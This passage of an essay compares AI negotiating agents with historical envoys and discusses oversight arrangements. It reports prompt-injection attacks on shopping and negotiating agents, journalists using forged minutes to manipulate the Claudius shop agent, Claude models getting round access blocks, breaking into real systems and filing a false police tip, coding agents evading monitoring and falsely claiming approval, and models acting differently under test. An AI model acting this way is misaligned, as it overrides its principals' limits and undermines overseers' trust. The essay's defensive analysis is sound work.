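An ambassador usually handled a few negotiations at a time, but a firm can run thousands of AI delegates at once. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate more supplier deals than their staff could manage. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a single competition in which AI agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other.

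Suppose a firm's delegates conduct 10,000 talks a day and refer only 2% of them. If a person needs five minutes to answer each of the 200 questions, the answers take 16.7 hours a day. One employee working eight hours can answer 96, so the backlog grows by 104 questions a day. After a week, the delegates are waiting days for an answer instead of two hours, and referral is as slow as the post. The firm needs three people to keep up, which it can afford if the deals are large but not if each one saves a few dollars. Presidents and foreign secretaries were also short of time, though they had far fewer questions to answer.

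Reviewers' answers may also get worse. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes tune the requests out. This lowers $q$ in the rule above. If a tired reviewer catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, asking is worthwhile only for losses above 1,000, rather than 250. The firm might still rely on this check even though it misses four errors in five. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI, warns that monitoring may not work for agents that operate at such speed and scale.

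A rule for single decisions also misses small errors that recur. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between AI agents in supply chains, points out that automation multiplies systematic errors as well as gains. Suppose a firm's delegates sign 10,000 contracts a day and accept an unnecessary fee of 5 in each. The firm loses 50,000 a day, but no single contract comes near the threshold of 250, so the delegates never ask for approval. An envoy who misunderstood his instructions spoiled one treaty, but a misunderstanding in a prompt can spoil thousands of contracts before anyone reads one. The firm would do better to have someone examine a random sample of finished contracts each morning.

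### Settle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones

The principal can also address these difficulties without granting broad powers, by letting the delegate settle whatever her rules clearly cover and making it ask about the rest. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the researcher reviews every item, she might as well answer the letters herself, but an occasional look at the overall pattern won't show her whether the agent respects her commitments. The paper proposes that, before the agent starts, she write down rules, values and the conditions under which it must ask her. She would then inspect its work and revise what she wrote. The delegation envelopes described earlier are a formal version of this approach.

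This arrangement requires the principal to take time to write the rules and to stay available for questions. Its main weakness is that the delegate has to recognise a doubtful case. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 talks contain a serious error, and 60 of those are among the 200 that the delegates refer. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors in the referred talks will stop 48. The other 52 go through, 40 of them because the delegates had no doubts and did not refer the talks.

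Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes an example of this kind of error. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, making 186 deals without consulting anyone. (Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world.) One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Asking him would have prevented this, but the agent had little reason to ask because the snowboard suited his tastes so well.

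A better interview beforehand might also have prevented it, without anyone having to wait for an answer during the talks. In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after chatting with each participant for about five minutes. Agents and their owners agreed on how to rank 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners, not because they traded badly.

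### Sign ad referendum

The delegate could also bargain at full speed and sign ad referendum, so that the principal answers one question instead of twenty. This makes sense only for the larger deals, because reading 10,000 provisional contracts a day at five minutes each would take 833 hours, the work of more than a hundred people.

The wait also puts the seller at risk, as it did the duke. Suppose that by the time the principal answers, the market price is equally likely to have risen or fallen by 10. If it has risen, she confirms and gains 10 at the seller's expense. If it has fallen, she refuses and buys elsewhere. Her freedom to refuse costs the seller 5 on average, so the seller should charge about 5 more for a provisional sale than for a final one. Eighteenth-century custom reduced this risk by allowing a ruler to refuse a treaty only if the envoy had exceeded his instructions. Two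 firms could write the same restriction into their standard terms.

### Ask a second agent

A second AI agent can check a deal in seconds, before the offer lapses. Suppose a check costs 1 in total and catches half of the errors. By the same rule, the check is worth making for any deal in which an error could cost more than 20.

But the second agent may make the same mistakes as the first. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, conclude that systems of several agents bring extra cost and correlated failure along with specialisation. If the checker therefore catches only 5% of the delegate's errors, the threshold rises from 20 to 200. The checker also knows no more about the principal than her delegate does, so a checker with the same interview notes would probably have approved the snowboard.

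A counterpart could also deceive both agents with the same message. 凤凰网 reports that new tactics weakened an agent's ability to serve its user in some of the 180,000 AI negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran. In one, an agent tried to get confidential information from its opponent with a prompt injection, a command hidden in ordinary text.

Models differ in how well they resist such commands, which is a reason to use a different model for the check. In the Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. When a business hid commands in its description, GPT-4o often sent it all the payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Showing the checker only the final terms and the principal's rules would be safer still, because it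 would never read the counterpart's messages.

### Agree on slower deadlines

The two sides could instead agree to keep every offer open until, say, noon the next day. Governments once had to negotiate at the speed of ships, but firms that deploy AI negotiators can choose their own pace. Longer deadlines would also leave time for second thoughts. In the *Trent* affair, letters took two weeks to arrive, and ambassadors used the interval to work out a compromise, according to Foreman's *Postal Pitfalls, From Beacons to Emails*. However, prices might change overnight, and someone would have to bear that risk.

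The strongest objection to this, and to any arrangement that involves waiting, is that a rival who doesn't wait may win the deal. The best evidence comes from the same Microsoft market, where Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Being first gave a business 10 to 30 times the chance of a sale. In such a market, a seller would gain more by answering faster than by making a better offer, and a seller who had to ask a human before making a proposal would hardly sell anything.

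That experiment used models from 2025 in an artificial market, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents choose between options, still requires a model to show that it has overcome this habit before its preferences can be measured. That suggests researchers don't yet take the improvement for granted, though it doesn't show how many current models have the problem.

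Even in the Microsoft experiment, the sellers' speed mattered only because the buyers' agents accepted the first offer. A buyer can prevent this with ordinary code that blocks any purchase before noon, so that her agent has to compare every offer that arrives by then. She has good reason to do so, since she is the one who misses the better offers. A seller's delegate could also send a quick proposal within limits its principal has already approved, and refer only the buyer's requested changes back to the principal.

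The objection is harder to answer when several buyers want the same thing. A landlord with one flat and five interested tenants may wait until noon, because the fifth might offer more than the first. But a landlord who needs a tenant today will probably take the first agent that can sign, and a tenant whose agent has to ask for approval will lose the flat.

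## How AI delegates differ from envoys

A tenant who badly wants a flat may let her AI agent sign the lease on its own, as rulers once let their envoys sign treaties. But rulers could count on an envoy's fear of disgrace, and they could often refuse to ratify what he had signed. The tenant has neither protection, though she can test her agent before she uses it and switch it off in a second.

### An agent with nothing to lose

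Envoys who displeased their principals could lose a great deal. Chonghou and Qishan were both sentenced to death, and Erskine went without a diplomatic post for more than a decade. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law depends on the fear of such losses. The law keeps human agents loyal by putting their income, reputation or freedom at risk, and an AI agent has none of these to lose.

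This is a reason to give AI delegates narrower powers. Jacobs's account of the American envoys also supports it, since he thought they disobeyed partly because they had little to fear from dismissal.

Self-interest also sometimes leads embassy staff to concede too much, because a signed agreement looks good in their annual review. An AI delegate has no annual review, but the companies that build and run it have interests of their own. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and hid the sponsorship, when the operator's instructions prompted them to. A shopping agent could therefore come with a built-in arrangement that would have made an envoy a traitor for taking the other side's money. A principal should be cautious about letting an agent choose between sellers if one of them pays the agent's provider.

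### Testing, logs and recall

A firm can test an AI delegate in 1,000 practice negotiations overnight, which a ruler could not do with an envoy. If the firm finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%, provided that the real negotiations resemble the practice ones. At 10,000 negotiations a day, a rate of 0.3% or less could still mean up to 30 serious errors a day.

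An AI delegate may also behave differently when it is being tested. An automated system at Anthropic examines its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, so it's hard to know how much to discount the audit results.

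A firm can also keep a log of everything its delegate does, whereas a ruler had to rely on her envoy's letters. But a log helps only if someone checks the relevant part. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, according to SecurityWeek. The search missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic found only in August. That batch contained a break-in from January, so Anthropic took at least six months to learn of it, longer than the 14 weeks Congress waited for news of the peace of 1782.

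Firms can recall AI delegates much faster than governments could once recall envoys. Polk's recall order took almost six weeks to reach Trist, who ignored it. In October 2026 Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. A firm could cancel all its delegates' credentials in the same way, and the delegates couldn't ignore this if sellers and payment firms checked those credentials. Fast recall makes it safer to grant broad powers where mistakes show up quickly. But it doesn't help with a bad clause that nobody notices for a year, or cancel contracts the delegates have already signed.

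### Claude gets around restrictions

Anthropic cut off web access because of incidents it described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). When a token or a fee blocked access to some data, Claude found a way around it. Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

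On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that Anthropic didn't tell them for months.

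These cases suggest how a delegate might treat a spending limit, though none of them was a negotiation and Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact. Suppose a firm forbids any paper order above $5,000 and its delegate wants $6,000 of paper. The delegate could place two $3,000 orders, each of which would pass the check, so the firm also needs a limit on the week's total.

It is hard to say how often delegates would do this, and the closest figures come from programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of them. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Even at a tenth of that rate, 10,000 talks a day would produce 20 cases a day.

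The models may have been pursuing their task too single-mindedly rather than following aims of their own. Anthropic concluded this about the more serious break-ins, where some models tried to abandon the exercise they had been given but the rest kept trying to solve it. If the models were too single-minded, telling a delegate more firmly what to achieve could make the problem worse. Code that the delegate can't change is a safer way to enforce important limits.

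### Journalists take over a shop

An AI delegate also has to resist people who want to change its mind. In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test Claudius, a Claude agent that ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with customers in a workplace chat. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima.

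Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

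Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until the first journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes as real, and everything was free again.

The journalists won by changing the agent's instructions, so they hardly needed to bargain. It is as if the duke had handed the envoy a letter supposedly from the ruler, raising the price limit to 150. An envoy would have checked the seal or the cipher. An AI agent reads its principal's orders and a stranger's messages in the same text, and Cheong and colleagues argue that it can't reliably tell them apart. A principal should therefore send any change to the limits through a channel that the counterpart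 can't write to.

These models are now a year old, and Anthropic told Stern that the shop's version had fewer safeguards than its public products. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company that built the shop, told Fortune (2026) in June that AI was ready to run a vending business, but that it still became "a bit overwhelmed" when people asked it for a hundred things at once.

Anthropic had similar trouble in its own offices. In *Project Vend* (2025), it suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This looks like localitis, except that an envoy might take years to adopt the host's point of view and Claudius took hours. The AI chief executive didn't help much, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Requiring Claudius to follow a fixed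 procedure of checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price worked better.

### The same mistake in every contract

The chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A firm that uses thousands of copies of one model as delegates has this problem on a larger scale.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the problem in AI agents that forecast events. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If $N$ forecasters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth

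$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and even a million would be worth only about 1.5. Using different models helps somewhat. With a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are worth 2.2. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the answers may have leaked into their training data.

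If delegates' errors in bargaining are similarly correlated, a firm's losses will be less predictable. Suppose it signs 1,000 contracts a day, each with a 1% chance of an error that costs 500. If the errors are independent, the firm loses about 5,000 a day and will rarely lose more than 10,000. If the errors always occur together, it loses 500,000 on about one day in 100 and nothing on the rest. The average loss is the same, but the firm may go bankrupt in the second case. Real delegates' errors would fall somewhere in between.

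Counterparts can make this worse, because a seller who finds an argument that works on one copy can use it on all of them. A trick that fooled one ambassador might not have fooled the next. But shared errors are easier to correct. Once the firm finds one, it can fix every copy within minutes by changing a single prompt. The firm should therefore limit what all its delegates together can commit in an hour, so that it has time to notice a mistake before the losses become ruinous.

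### When the delegate knows more

Governments trusted envoys partly because letters were slow, but also because envoys knew things that the capital didn't, such as whether a foreign government was about to fall. An AI delegate works from what its principal has told it, what it can look up and what the counterpart writes.

An AI delegate can have better information than its principal on some matters. If it has just collected quotes from 200 suppliers, it has better information about the day's prices than she does, so she can sensibly let it decide what to offer and whom to approach first. But it can't account for the fact that she may close a branch next month unless she has mentioned it, so she should keep the decisions that depend on her own plans.

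An AI delegate can also be badly mistaken about its surroundings, whereas an envoy did not have to wonder whether the other party was real. Before the break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

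The principal could tell her delegate more about her plans, but the delegate could then reveal more. If it knows that the ruler needs the port by spring, it may tell the duke. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents handed over 124 emails, containing information such as bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner claimed the request was urgent.

### Contracts that nobody ratifies

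Governments can usually refuse to ratify a treaty their envoys have signed, but most commercial contracts bind as soon as one side accepts the other's offer. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the principal may have to pay even if the delegate exceeded a limit the other side didn't know about.

Guesswork is much more dangerous when a delegate's contracts bind at once, because the principal has to honor them even if the delegate guessed wrong. A ruler could keep the agreements in which her envoys had guessed well and refuse the rest.

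The principal can recover some of this protection by following Tomašev and colleagues' advice on actions that are hard to undo. A firm might give its delegate wide discretion to buy goods it can return within two weeks, but no authority to sign a five-year lease.

### Should an AI delegate ever do what Trist did?

Trist ignored his recall because he thought obeying it would harm his country. There is a case for letting an AI delegate do the same, because nobody can foresee everything and literal obedience can defeat an order's purpose. Suppose a bakery tells its delegate to buy a ton of flour from a certain mill by Friday for at most 600. On Thursday the mill announces that its flour is contaminated. If the delegate follows its instructions and buys the flour anyway, the bakery can't bake. Buying clean flour elsewhere for 620 would break the instructions about the mill and the price, but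 it would get the bakery the usable flour it wanted.

Part of this problem is interpretation. Under agency law, agents should read their instructions reasonably, and no reasonable agent would think the bakery wanted contaminated flour. So the delegate can refuse the flour without really disobeying. Buying from another mill at 620 is harder to justify, because the bakery set a price limit and may have had a reason for choosing the first mill.

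The delegate should usually ask before departing from its instructions. Suppose that a justified departure gains the principal 100 and a mistaken one loses her 300. A delegate whose departures are justified 80% of the time gains her 20 on average. If it asks first, which sets her back 10, and she always answers correctly, she gains 70 on average. Trist couldn't ask, because the answer would have taken weeks and the Mexican government might have fallen by then, but the bakery's manager can probably answer within the hour.

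If nobody answers, departing from instructions seems worthwhile when the average gain is 20, but it loses 20 on average if the delegate is right only 70% of the time. The principal seldom knows how often the delegate is right, and the delegate's own estimate may be too confident. Its explanation may not help her either. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible reasons for an answer but left out what had influenced it.

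Letting an AI delegate depart from its instructions when circumstances change would also give counterparts something to exploit, because many would claim that circumstances had changed. In the newsroom, people used forged minutes and an invented rule to make that claim to Claudius.

For now, I think an AI delegate should be free to do less than its instructions require but not to commit its principal to more than they allow. The bakery's delegate should refuse the contaminated flour, ask the second mill to hold a ton and message the manager. If the manager doesn't answer, it should release the ton. The bakery will sometimes miss a good deal this way, but it can prevent many of these losses by authorising the delegate in advance to pay any reputable mill up to 650 in an emergency. Instructions should also cover cases where waiting is dangerous, such as when an insurance policy is about to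 lapse.

A principal can find out whether her delegate deserves more freedom before granting it. Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business to see where it fails. A firm could similarly have its delegate record each time it would have departed from its instructions, and later check how many of those departures would have turned out well. In the example above, the delegate has to be right more than 75% of the time for departures to be worthwhile, so 190 good ones out of 200 would be encouraging, though less so if no counterpart had been trying to talk the delegate into them.
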